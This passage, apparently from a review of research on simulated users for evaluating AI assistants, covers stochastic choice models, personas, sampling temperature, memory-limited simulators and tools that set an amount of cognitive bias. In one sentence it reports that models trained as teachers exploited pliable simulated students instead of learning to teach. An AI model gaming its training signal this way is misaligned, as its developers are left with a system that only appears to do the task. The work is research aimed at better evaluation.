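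Sung and Wincelberg illustrate this with two imaginary people, Anne and Bob. Both have a common type of utility function in which one number, r, measures aversion to risk. Anne's r is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.3, so Anne is more cautious, and her choices are also less noisy. When the choice is between a sure $8 and an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure money 60% of the time and Bob 57%, as one would expect. When all the amounts triple, Anne takes the sure money 62% of the time and Bob 65%, so the model now predicts that Bob will choose the safe option more often than Anne, even though he is less averse to risk.

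This happens because tripling the amounts multiplies every utility gap by 3 to the power 1 − r. Anne's gaps grow by a factor of 1.25 and Bob's by 2.16, while their noise stays the same. Bob already had a mild preference for the safe option, and he now follows it much more consistently, while Anne hardly changes. An analyst who fitted this model to the larger gambles alone would still estimate that Bob is bolder than Anne, even though he picks the safe option more often.

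Earlier work found such reversals when everyone has the same noise. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester showed that the reversals can bias estimates of people's attitudes to both risk and delay. Sung and Wincelberg prove that, with the two most common utility functions, reversals occur even if noise differs between people and between pairs of gambles, as long as it varies smoothly. They recommend other utility functions that do not force reversals, such as mixtures of two common ones. They also cite an experiment in which real people did not reverse in this way. A simulated shopper whose settings come from £10 purchases may therefore behave quite unlike the person it simulates when buying a £500 flight, and a designer should check it against choices at the stakes it will face.

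Noise can also look like bias. In the common ratio effect, a departure from standard theory, people prefer a sure prize to a larger one that is only likely, but switch to the larger prize when both chances shrink by the same factor. In the standard theory, cutting both chances to a quarter cuts both utilities to a quarter, so the preference should not change. But the gap between the utilities also falls to a quarter. If the gap was 2, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 picks the sure prize 88% of the time in the first choice and its scaled-down version 62% of the time in the second. She switches towards the larger prize in 33% of cases and away from it in only 7%, which looks like a bias although she has none.

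Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend comparing majorities instead. Under the standard theory, someone who picks the sure prize more than half the time should also pick its scaled-down version more than half the time, and symmetric noise cannot change that. In an earlier review, 78% of 143 experiments had results consistent with the common ratio effect. By the majority test, 41% show it and 7% show the reverse. The majority test will miss some weaker cases of real bias, but noise can't easily explain why 41% is so much higher than 7%. A designer who copies the raw switching rate into a simulated user as a bias, and then adds Boltzmann noise, will count part of the effect twice.

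### Telling real cycles from noise

A traveller who picks flight A over B, B over C and C over A has made a cycle of choices. If these choices reflect her real preferences, no set of utilities can describe them, and neither a tremble nor Boltzmann choice will reproduce her behaviour. But errors can also produce cycles. Suppose she prefers A to B to C and has a 10% tremble. Her choices form a cycle 9% of the time, and nine out of ten of those cycles include C over A, because that takes one slip while the opposite cycle takes two. With Boltzmann choice at gaps of 2, 2 and 4, cycles occur 2.8% of the time and are equally common in both directions. So even a clear surplus of cycles in one direction doesn't prove that anyone has cyclical preferences.

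Repeating each choice many times allows better tests. In the best-known test, someone who picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time should also pick A over C at least half the time. Any fixed order with symmetric noise passes this test, but random preference can fail it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober show this in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) with the example of an adviser whose student offers her a choice of two meeting places each time they meet. Out of 30 choices between each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Her majorities form a cycle because she picks whichever place is nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days.

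Random preference has a test of its own, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser satisfies the triangle inequality, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ is exactly 1, the maximum allowed. Someone with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 70% violates it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1. No mixture of preference orders could produce her choices, even though her majority choices are transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the inequality to data from many earlier studies and found no more violations than chance would produce.

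People whose choices random preference can explain may still be inconsistent in the ordinary sense. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) found that 4 of 26 participants in two well-known experiments had cyclical majorities that random preference could explain. It compares such people to a politician who is a firm republican or an astute socialist depending on a coin toss. An assistant could do little for such a user by averaging their past choices, and would do better to find out which preference they hold today.

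Boltzmann choice requires the log-odds of choosing A over C to equal the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes an experiment in which people picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. Boltzmann choice then predicts 88% for KitKat over fruit snacks, but the actual figure was 61%. However, these figures are averages over many people, and they can arise without any individual error if roughly half the participants always want chocolate and the rest always want fruit. Si found that differences in taste alone explained this experiment, and another on judging images, better than difficulty in comparing the options did. Designers should therefore test a formula on repeated choices by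 the same person rather than on choices pooled across people.

Some cycles survive these objections. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times as well as repeated choices. People decide faster when their preference is stronger, so someone who picks A more often than B, and more quickly when she does, very probably prefers A even if her errors are lopsided. Among the cycles of options for which this method could establish every preference, 19% in one dataset and 14% in another involved preferences that really ran in a circle. Most of these came from chains of small trade-offs. For example, a traveller might repeatedly accept a slightly longer journey to save £10, then find the last flight so long that she would pay £60 to return to the first. A designer who wants this behaviour has to build it in as a bias, since a higher error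 rate will not produce it.

The language model that plays the user may also have no stable preferences to which a designer could add errors. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, without a reasoning step, which of two moral violations was worse. They tested 12 sets of choices per model. The majority answers fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, and a mixture of rankings could explain only 13. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when they averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral ranking, which matched none of the rankings in their individual sets.

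Shopping choices may be more orderly than moral ones, but a designer should check this before adding noise to a model's own choices. A safer design puts the utilities and the error formula in ordinary code, has that code make the choice, and uses the language model only to put the choice into words. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* does something similar with its fixed rules.

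## Personas, instructions to make mistakes, and sampling temperature

A designer who leaves the choices to the language model can still make those choices less perfect in three simple ways. She can describe a person for the model to play, tell the model to make mistakes, or raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model's output more random.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score zᵢ for every token i that could come next, and the program then draws one with probability

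P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. A persona or an instruction is part of the text the model reads, so it changes the scores. Temperature leaves the scores alone and changes how closely the draw follows them. Near T = 0 the program always takes the top-scoring token, at T = 1 it uses the model's own probabilities, and a higher T evens them out.

The formula is Boltzmann choice with β = 1/T, but the scores reflect how likely a token is to come next in the text, not how much the customer values each option, so temperature doesn't directly control how rational she is. If the model assigns a probability close to 1 to this customer writing "the 9:40 flight, please", she will nearly always choose the 9:40, even if another flight is almost as good for her.

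### Describing a person

How much a persona helps depends on what is in it. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the paper) then answered the same questions as each participant, working from different amounts of information.

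The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. With only demographic details such as age, race and party, the model gave the participant's own answer 60.4% of the time. A short self-description by the participant did no better, at 59.7%, and always picking the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%. The interview raised accuracy to 69.4%, and adding survey answers to the interview raised it to 72.8%. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

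Tests of assistants often use personas only a line or two long, like the one for Mei Davis in *τ-bench*. If these work like the short self-descriptions, they probably change a simulated customer's tone more than her choices. But a designer may not need a full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy was still 67.1%.

Richer personas also made the simulated sample as a whole more lifelike. The combined interviews and surveys reduced seven of eight statistical distortions by about half. For example, the spread of simulated answers rose from 70% of the human spread to 87%. The median factor by which the simulations exaggerated the effects of the five experiments fell from 8.2 to 4.9.

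The eighth distortion, hyper-rationality, did not shrink. In the economic games, the simulations stayed closer than people to the choice that earns the most money. In one game, a player can send money to a partner and hope to get some back. Participants sent 68% of their money on average, and the simulations with the richest personas sent 52%. The simulations also did not predict well who would be generous. Within each game, simulated and actual choices had an average correlation of about 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices on the two occasions.

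The name of this distortion is a little misleading. Someone who shares money with a stranger may care about the stranger, in which case sharing is not a mistake. The games are therefore at least as much evidence that the simulations have the wrong preferences about other people as that errors are missing.

Rich personas seem to help less when the questions are far from what the persona covers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people from the *Twin-2K-500* dataset and compared them with models given their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a score with partial credit for close answers, models scored 0.748 with full personas, 0.746 with demographics alone and 0.734 with no persona. Models with full personas tracked differences between people somewhat better, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

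The interviews by Park and colleagues, by contrast, contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. So a designer simulating a realistic airline customer should probably collect facts about how that person travels rather than her life story.

Personas can also have too much influence. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) gave two models the profiles of 14,000 respondents to a European survey and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. The models' answers were closer than real people's to the typical answer for a profile, but their correlation with the answers of the particular person was below 0.3. A simulated traveller with a thrifty persona may therefore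 take the cheapest flight every time, while real thrifty people sometimes pay extra for a window seat.

Giving the model less information did not solve this. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the attribute that a model relied on most, the model relied mainly on the next most important one for 13 of the 15 questions.

### Too much agreement from run to run

Personas make simulated users differ from one another, but they do little to make a simulated user's answers change when she is asked the same question twice, as real people's do. Park and colleagues checked this by running the simulations of 200 participants a second time with identical settings. The table shows the share of answers that stayed the same, both for the simulations with the richest personas and for the 200 participants themselves.

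| | Simulation, run twice | Participants, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 95% | 80% |
| Personality questions | 91% | 58% |
| Economic games | 87% | 53% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the participants had two weeks to change their minds and the simulations had none. But few of the attitudes in the survey should change in two weeks, so most of the difference on the survey is probably ordinary human inconsistency that the simulations lack.

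Other studies also found little variation between repeat runs. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores, and repeat conversations under the same conditions accounted for only about 7%. The personas differed in intensity by design, which raises the first figure. Suchecki and Florès found that rerunning a persona produced only 12% as much variation as people show beyond what their profile explains. This comparison overstates how much error the simulated users lack, because the human variation also includes lasting differences between people with the same profile.

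Choosing simulators by their accuracy can make this problem worse. Suppose a person answers a yes/no question against her own preference 14% of the time, the error rate estimated earlier for students choosing between drugs. A simulator that always gives her preferred answer will match her 86% of the time. One that errs as often as she does, but independently of her, will match her only 76% of the time, although it behaves more like her. A developer who keeps the simulator that best matches people's recorded answers will therefore tend to keep one that is too steady.

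### Telling the model to make mistakes

The simplest instructions describe how the user writes. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes a prompt for a careless typist who mistypes roughly one word in five and never corrects the errors. Another prompt describes an impatient user who writes a few words at a time, leaves out "please" and "thank you", and may answer a clarifying question with "just guess".

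These prompts target real differences, since simulated customers write longer and politer messages than people do. But a model tends to apply an instruction to every message. Real customers sometimes say "please", so a simulated customer who never does is less polite than they are. Typos also don't change what the user chooses. A customer who types "teh blue one" still knows exactly which one she wants, and an assistant that can understand the misspelling has as easy a job as before.

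A model told only to make mistakes has to invent them. *Imitating Mistakes in a Learning Companion AI Agent for Online Peer Learning* (2025) shows that asking for an essay with grammatical errors does produce errors, but not necessarily those of the learner the model is supposed to imitate. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming, citing an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of bugs when given no guidance about which to make. The results were much more realistic when the prompt described common student errors and how often they occur, but someone had to collect that data first.

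A more promising approach is to give the model a reason for its mistakes. A child who thinks you add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms will say that 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5, and will make the same kind of mistake on the next sum. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated examples of schoolwork in which each wrong answer matches a specific misconception, then trained models on them. The trained models were better at giving the wrong answers that a particular misconception leads to.

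A designer can borrow the idea without any training. The designer can tell the model that the traveller believes the cheapest fare allows changes, rather than that she sometimes misunderstands fares. She should then make mistakes where that belief matters, and repeat them, as people do with some errors. This works for gaps in knowledge and misconceptions, but it doesn't produce the slips that people make on one occasion and not on the next.

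### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature can produce such slips, but how many it adds depends on how the model already divides its probability among the possible answers. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives one of them 80% at T = 1, or odds of 4 to 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so at T = 2 they are 2 to 1 and the model gives the less likely answer a third of the time. If the model starts at 99.9%, the odds fall from 999 to 1 to about 32 to 1, and it gives the other answer only 3% of the time.

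Models are often certain where people are not. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a short sentence with "even" or "only". For example, "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is not a good baker. For sentences with "only", people's ratings averaged 4.31, while the model answered 5 in all 2,400 runs at a temperature of 1. Varying the temperature from 0 to 2 on a subset of the sentences hardly changed the model's answers.

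The variety that a higher temperature adds may be the wrong kind. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) compared the first word that 100 people and 100 runs of each of three models gave for each of 490 cue words. For "beach", 47% of people said "sand", while the largest model, Qwen, gave it every time. The 100 people gave an average of 38.4 different words per cue, while Qwen gave 1.4 at a temperature of 1 and only 2.6 at a temperature of 2.

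The smaller model Mistral went from 14.5 different words to 33.8, close to the human figure. But its score for how common its answers are among people fell from 1.50 to 0.63, far below the 1.67 that people score. It came close to human variety by giving words that few people, if any, would have thought of. A simulated customer at that setting might pick the wrong flight as often as people do, but pick flights that hardly anyone would book by mistake.

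Higher temperatures can also distort the correlations between answers. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared how strongly answers to different questionnaires correlate in people and in three models. As the temperature rose above each model's default, the correlations in all three models moved further from those in people.

A simulator's baseline variation depends heavily on the model. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated runs of GPT-5.2 at a temperature of 1 produced 72% of the variability found between people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. A designer who moves a simulator to a new model should therefore measure its variation again. Studies usually find too little variation. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed nine papers that had measured it, and only two had found as much as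 in people. One of the other seven had tried temperatures up to 1.2.

Higher temperatures did help in a study of business decisions. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave language models the tasks from nine laboratory experiments, such as deciding how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. People's orders varied widely, while even strong models kept choosing the same few quantities. The researchers measured this gap as the average distance the simulated answers would have to move to match the human distribution. They tried temperatures from 0.5 to 4 and different rules for excluding unlikely tokens. With the best settings, the gap for Qwen-32B shrank by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment.

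This doesn't contradict the results for "only". A model that orders 10 units probably gives some probability to 9, 11 and 12 as well, so a higher temperature can make it choose those numbers more often. The stock-ordering prompt also let the model write up to 300 words before it gave a number, and a chance difference early in the reasoning can lead to a different order. When the model rated Mike and the others, it had five possible values and had to give one straight away.

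Above a temperature of about 1.5, however, many more runs failed to produce a usable number. Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts at each answer and left the runs that still failed out of the results. The best temperature differed between experiments, and the researchers found it by comparing the output with human data. They measured the improvement on those same data, so the gain on a new task could well be smaller. A designer without human data for the task would have no way to choose the temperature.

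Simulated orders can also match the overall spread of people's orders without matching their sequence. People in these experiments tended to react to recent events, for instance by ordering more after a day of high demand. The models often settled on one quantity and repeated it. A higher temperature will make a repeated order vary, but the variation won't depend on the previous day's sales.

### Why many runs are not many people

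Suppose half of all travellers always want an aisle seat and the other half always want a window. A model that picks between the two at random, with equal probability, will produce about the same totals over 100 runs. But each real traveller makes the same choice every time, while two runs of the model agree only half the time. An assistant that remembers a customer's last seat would serve every real traveller well but do no better than chance with the simulated ones. To imitate a population, a designer needs different personas with stable preferences, not just more runs of the same one.

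Repeated runs are also a poor stand-in for one person over time, because people repeat some of their errors, while each run samples its errors anew. The runs vary most where the model gives several next words similar probabilities, which may be unrelated to the choices the customer is torn about. Much of the variation can be in the wording. For example, one run may open with "Hi" and another with "Hello, I need some help" before both ask for the same refund. To find out whether temperature has added any human inconsistency, a designer should compare the choices across runs and ignore the phrasing.

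### Training simulators to stay in character

Some designers try to make simulated users less steady, but others train them to be steadier, because models that play a person over a long conversation often stop behaving like that person. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated patient with depression who is "cured" after a few kind words, and a simulated student who is easily talked into a learning style that is easier to teach. Earlier researchers had found that models being trained as teachers exploited this weakness instead of learning to teach.

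Abdulhai and colleagues measured consistency by using a second language model as a judge. It checked whether each message fitted the persona, whether it contradicted an earlier message, and whether the conversation so far still implied the right answers to questions about the persona. They then trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for messages that the judge said fitted the persona. Scores on that measure rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. Because the same judge provided the training reward, part of the gain may reflect its biases, although human ratings of ten conversations also showed improvement.

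Models are too steady in surveys and not steady enough in conversation because the two tests differ. Each run of a survey question starts from the same prompt. In a long conversation, the assistant's messages accumulate and influence the simulated user, and the model's training to be cheerful and helpful makes it harder to stay in character as someone gloomy or stubborn.

Consistency training can also remove realistic human behaviour. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that people change their minds and that their method may penalise justified changes. For example, a patient who feels slightly better after a good session is still in character, as is a traveller who gives up her aisle seat to sit beside a friend.

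Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICon*, offer a useful way to distinguish faults in simulated people from human inconsistency. They questioned 63 people and eight groups of simulated personas, basing each follow-up question on earlier answers. They also checked factual claims on the web and repeated the opening questions at the end. A simulated person who first says they have two children and later says they have none has failed. But the researchers did not count conflicting preferences or traits as contradictions, because a real person can be outgoing and still prefer to stay at home.

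None of the eight groups matched the people's overall consistency. The model trained by Abdulhai and colleagues was in one of the two lowest-scoring groups, so training a model to stay in character in one kind of conversation may not prepare it for persistent questioning. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because five of the other groups ran on the newer Gemini 3 Flash.

Designers can therefore hold facts and choices to different standards. A simulated customer's age, family and past orders should stay the same throughout, unless she has a reason to misremember them. Her choices should vary about as much as people's do, so the target for agreement on close calls is nearer 75% than 100%. Checks that reward all consistency alike would push agreement too high. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) points out that checking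 a simulated user for self-contradiction confirms only surface details such as name and job, not the deeper preferences that govern how the user reacts. A simulated customer could pass such a check by repeating her name and order number correctly, even if she accepted every flight the assistant suggested.

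## Building in memory limits and set amounts of bias

Personas, instructions and temperature change how a model behaves, but the model has still read everything and can usually work out the right answer. A designer can instead cause mistakes by limiting the information available to the simulated user. A simulated customer who remembers only four things from a long message will make a mistake when she needs a fifth, and the designer doesn't have to set the error rate in advance.

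### Simulated pupils who forget what they read

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tried this with reading tests. They had over 71,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11, covering 750 questions on 156 texts. One question, on a text about New Year traditions, asks what colour of underwear to wear in Brazil to wish for love. Reading tests suit this kind of study because the answers are in the text, so the researchers can control what information the simulated pupil has.

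The pupils got 68.7% of the questions right on average. Balog and Bakken then asked six language models to answer as a typical Norwegian 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly". The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the most capable of the six, scored highest. Translating the prompt into Norwegian made almost no difference.

Their alternative, the Cognitively Bounded User Simulator, has three steps.

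1. The model reads the text and writes down at most C facts from it, without answering any questions.
2. The program removes the text.
3. The model receives a question and answers it from those facts alone.

The model can take a test in two ways, each with its own memory limit, C. In single-pass reading, it picks its facts before it sees any questions, and C is 4. In targeted scanning, it sees the question first and searches the text for relevant facts, and C is 2. Balog and Bakken took these limits from psychology, where a common estimate is that adults can hold about four items in mind. They did not tune the limits to the pupils' scores.

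To judge the results, they split the school classes into two halves and compared every simulator with the first half. The noise floor is the difference between the two halves, which are both samples of real people. A simulator that came this close to the first half would be indistinguishable from another group of pupils. The table gives the results for one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Gap in average score (points) | Difference in spread of scores (0 = identical) | Average gap across six difficulty levels (points) | Rank correlation of question difficulty |
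|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of real pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Persona only | 27.9 | 0.679 | 28.5 | 0.18 |
| Persona, correct answers flipped at random | 0.1 | 0.102 | 13.0 | 0.07 |
| Single-pass reading, 4 facts | 3.7 | 0.093 | 6.9 | 0.30 |
| Same, but 4 facts drawn at random from 12 | 0.4 | 0.084 | 9.2 | 0.27 |
| Targeted scanning, 2 facts | 23.8 | 0.475 | 24.4 | 0.30 |

Single-pass reading removed most of the gap in average scores, leaving 3.1 to 12.9 points across the six models. Targeted scanning narrowed the gap much less, and the simulated pupils still got more than 90% of the questions right. A model that has the question can nearly always find the two facts that matter, so a limit of two has little effect.

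### Why flipping answers is not enough

The third row of the table is a control, for which Balog and Bakken randomly changed correct persona-only answers to incorrect ones until the average matched the pupils'. For Llama, they had to change about 29% of its correct answers. This is in effect a tremble on the questions the model would have got right.

By the first two measures, flipping does about as well as the memory limit. It matches the average almost exactly, and its spread of individual scores is nearly as close to the pupils' (0.102 against 0.093). In Balog and Bakken's own figures, the spread hardly differs from that of single-pass reading, although they write that flipping fails to reproduce the pupils' spread. Flipping clearly fails to match the pupils in which questions go wrong.

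Suppose a test has an easy question, which 95% of pupils get right, and a hard one, which 45% get right, for an average of 70%. A model with a persona gets both right every time, so the designer makes a random 30% of its answers wrong, and it scores 70% on each question. This matches the real average, but the simulated pupils miss the easy question six times as often as real pupils and the hard one only about half as often. On a test with many questions of both kinds, chance would determine which ones looked hardest. A tutoring assistant that practised on these simulated pupils would learn to spend as much time on the easy question as on the hard one.

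In the real data, the rank correlation between pupils' and simulated difficulty after flipping was 0.07 for Llama and 0.09 for a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was higher, at 0.22 and 0.27, only slightly below the figures before flipping. This is probably because the persona-only models failed a few questions, which pupils also found hard. Those questions still stand out after flipping and keep the Pearson correlation up, while the order of the other questions is close to random.

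The memory limit does better, but by less than one might hope. Random guessing has a rank correlation of 0.32 with the pupils' difficulties, slightly higher than single-pass reading with Llama. This is because the question formats differ. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but very few of the questions that require ticking exactly the right set of boxes, and pupils also did worst on those. Some of the memory-limited simulators' correlation could also come from format. The average gap across difficulty levels is better evidence for the memory limit, since for both models it was about half as large as with flipping.

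Balog and Bakken also tried telling the model that it was a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right. Llama still scored far too high. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the instruction, and its rank correlation of 0.32 was slightly better than with either reading strategy, although its average and spread were further from the pupils' than with single-pass reading. Such a prompt can therefore work, but designers have to test it on every model.

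### How forgetting produces errors

The random-dropout test, in the fifth row of the table, measures whether it matters which facts the simulated pupil remembers. The model lists twelve important facts, and the program keeps four at random. The results were about as good as when the model chose its own four. Balog and Bakken conclude that the number of facts matters more than which ones the pupil remembers. But the model considered all twelve facts important, so the test does not cover pupils who remember something trivial and miss the point of the story.

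A memory limit can also make some questions harder than others without the designer setting an error rate for each. If the simulated pupil keeps four facts out of twelve, she has the fact needed for a one-fact question 4/12, or 33%, of the time. She has both facts needed for a two-fact question with probability 4/12 × 3/11, or 9%. If she otherwise guesses among three options, she gets the first question right 56% of the time and the second 39% of the time.

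This only helps if pupils find questions hard for that reason. In the Norwegian tests, 668 of the 750 questions can be answered from one place in the text, and a pupil may miss those because of an unfamiliar word or a lapse of attention. The other 82 mostly require pupils to connect different parts of the text. On those, targeted scanning raised Llama's ordinary correlation with pupils' difficulties from 0.28 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 0.41 to 0.59. Memory limits seem to reproduce the pattern of human errors best where memory is plausibly the cause.

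Balog and Bakken are careful about what they claim to have simulated. Their method caps how much a pupil remembers, but a capable model chooses the facts and writes them down accurately, whereas real children keep irrelevant details, miss the gist and misremember. The model can still use its general knowledge and rule out unlikely answers. The method doesn't represent tiredness or boredom, and it gives every simulated pupil the same capacity, although children's memories differ a good deal. A designer could fix this last problem by drawing a different capacity C for each pupil.

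The same method could work for a simulated customer. After each long message from the assistant, the program would keep a few facts and delete the rest, so the customer might ask again about a baggage fee the assistant has already mentioned. Because she would forget more after long messages than after short ones, an assistant in training would have a reason to be brief, which it wouldn't have if she forgot at random regardless of how it wrote.

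### Knowledge the designer cannot delete

Removing the text works because the program controls what the model can read, but the program can't remove what the model learned in training. A simulated traveller may know the rules of a fare class that hardly any real traveller has heard of, and the designer can only instruct the model to act as if she didn't.

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works. They paired obscure real items, such as the supplement psyllium husk, with invented ones that sounded similar, such as "Psyllyer humb". They told simulated people that they had never heard of the item and asked them to rate it from 1 to 7. If the model could set its knowledge aside, each real item and its invented counterpart should have received similar ratings.

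When asked directly, in 96 questions to each of two models, the simulated people always denied knowing the real item. But across five models and 88 items with a good record, they rated the real item an average of 0.32 points higher than its twin. This gap appeared in all five models, and asking the simulated people what they knew would not have revealed it. It is small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between good and bad items when the persona was an expert.

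For items with a bad record, the average gap was close to zero because two opposite effects largely cancelled out. Simulated people rated real household chemicals and food additives 0.36 points below their invented twins when the question was about safety, but rated real companies and organisations with a bad record 0.44 points above invented ones. Some of this may not reflect hidden knowledge, because a real name can sound more convincing than an invented one. People who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb, but Lee and colleagues did not ask any such people.

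Excess knowledge also shows up in the search queries simulated users write. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, used 100 short stories about people who need information. Crowd workers had already written search queries for each story. In one, a friend is worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model produced "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which uses terms the searcher would probably learn only from the results.

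The researchers collected 77,004 queries from eight models. They flagged a term if it was prominent in the relevant documents but absent from both the story and every human query on that topic. Flagged terms made up 7.4% of all terms, excluding very general ones, and appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. That average includes two conditions in which the researchers showed the model material from the relevant documents; with a plain prompt, the figure was 6.8%. The true figure may be much lower, because human reviewers judged that only 45.5% of a sample of flagged terms would require research. Many of the others were words that people know but would not think to type into a search box.

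Telling the model to avoid terms the story did not support reduced the share of queries with a flagged term from 33.5% to 20.7%. Asking it to write as an expert raised the share to 41.5%. No prompt eliminated the problem, but generating extra queries and selecting among them removed 99% of it. Ma and colleagues needed human queries and relevant documents to make that selection. A filter should be easier to build for a simulated airline customer, because the program has a record of everything she has been told and can reject a message that mentions a fare code she has never seen.

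The program needs a record of what the user knows before it can filter anything. *KnowSim* (2026) breaks the knowledge behind an answer into units that take two to four sentences to explain, and records which units build on others. The simulated user's level of expertise then determines which units she knows, half knows or does not know. Such a record can keep a novice from using an advanced idea before she has learned the basics, but the findings on ratings suggest that it will not stop the model's own knowledge from influencing her opinions.

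### Setting an amount of bias

A traveller who falls for a crossed-out price has all the information she needs and still chooses badly, so limiting a simulated traveller's memory and knowledge won't reproduce the error. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) offers a toolkit for errors of this kind. The designer picks a level of bias, and the program adjusts the model until it shows that much bias on a standard test.

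Liu and colleagues first tested whether a persona alone could set how biased a simulated user is. Earlier research suggests that training in economics can make people less prone to framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision. The team compared three simulated people: an economics professor, a shopkeeper with an otherwise identical description, and one with no description. Each answered 15 questions ten times, with four different models. On a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means that wording has no effect, the professor scored 0.29 with GPT-4o mini and the shopkeeper 0.62, as expected. With the other three models, the two scores were within 0.14 points of each other, and in two cases the professor was slightly more biased than the shopkeeper.

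The choice of model mattered more than the persona. The blank persona scored 0.19 with one model and 0.68 with another. Even the success with GPT-4o mini is uncertain, because with 150 answers per persona, the difference between professor and shopkeeper would fall just short of significance on a standard test. The pilot gives designers little reason to rely on job titles to set the amount of bias.

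*CoBRA* replaces the job title with a loop that starts by measuring the bias. The toolkit has two tests, adapted from famous experiments, for each of four biases: deferring to authority, following the crowd, seeking out evidence for what one already believes, and reacting to wording. One test of following the crowd describes a hotel where 75% of guests reuse their towels and asks what the simulated person would do. Every question has five possible answers, scored from 0 for the least biased to 4 for the most. If the model gives the 4-point answer half the time, the 3-point answer 30% of the time and the 2-point answer 20% of the time, its score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.3. The Cognitive Bias Index is the average score over all versions of the test.

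The program compares this index with the target, say 2.6, adjusts the model and measures again until the two match. It can adjust the model in three ways.

The simplest method is to prompt the model to act as if it had, for example, authority bias at a level of 35%. No other method is possible for models that can be used only through a company's servers.

The second works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The program records them when the model is told to have the bias, when it is told not to, and when it is told nothing. From the differences it extracts a direction v that stands for the bias. While the model answers, the program replaces the activations h in selected layers with

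h′ = h + λv,

where a larger λ means more bias. The recording without any instruction is there for a reason. Models trained to be safe often refuse to act biased, and a cruder comparison could pick up the direction for refusing instead.

The third is fine-tuning, or further training. The program trains one copy of the model on biased answers and another on unbiased ones, then adds some multiple of the difference between the two copies to the original model.

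All three methods worked on most tests with four open models. When Liu and colleagues turned the setting up, the index nearly always rose, with an average rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.94. Prompts covered the widest range, 2.57 points out of 4, but moved the index in jumps about twice as large as the other methods did. The weakest result was on a logic puzzle about testing a rule, where one version of the activation method had an average rank correlation of 0.43, with large differences between models. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 moved the index by no more than 0.12 points in the one model used for that test, which fits the idea that bias and randomness need separate controls.

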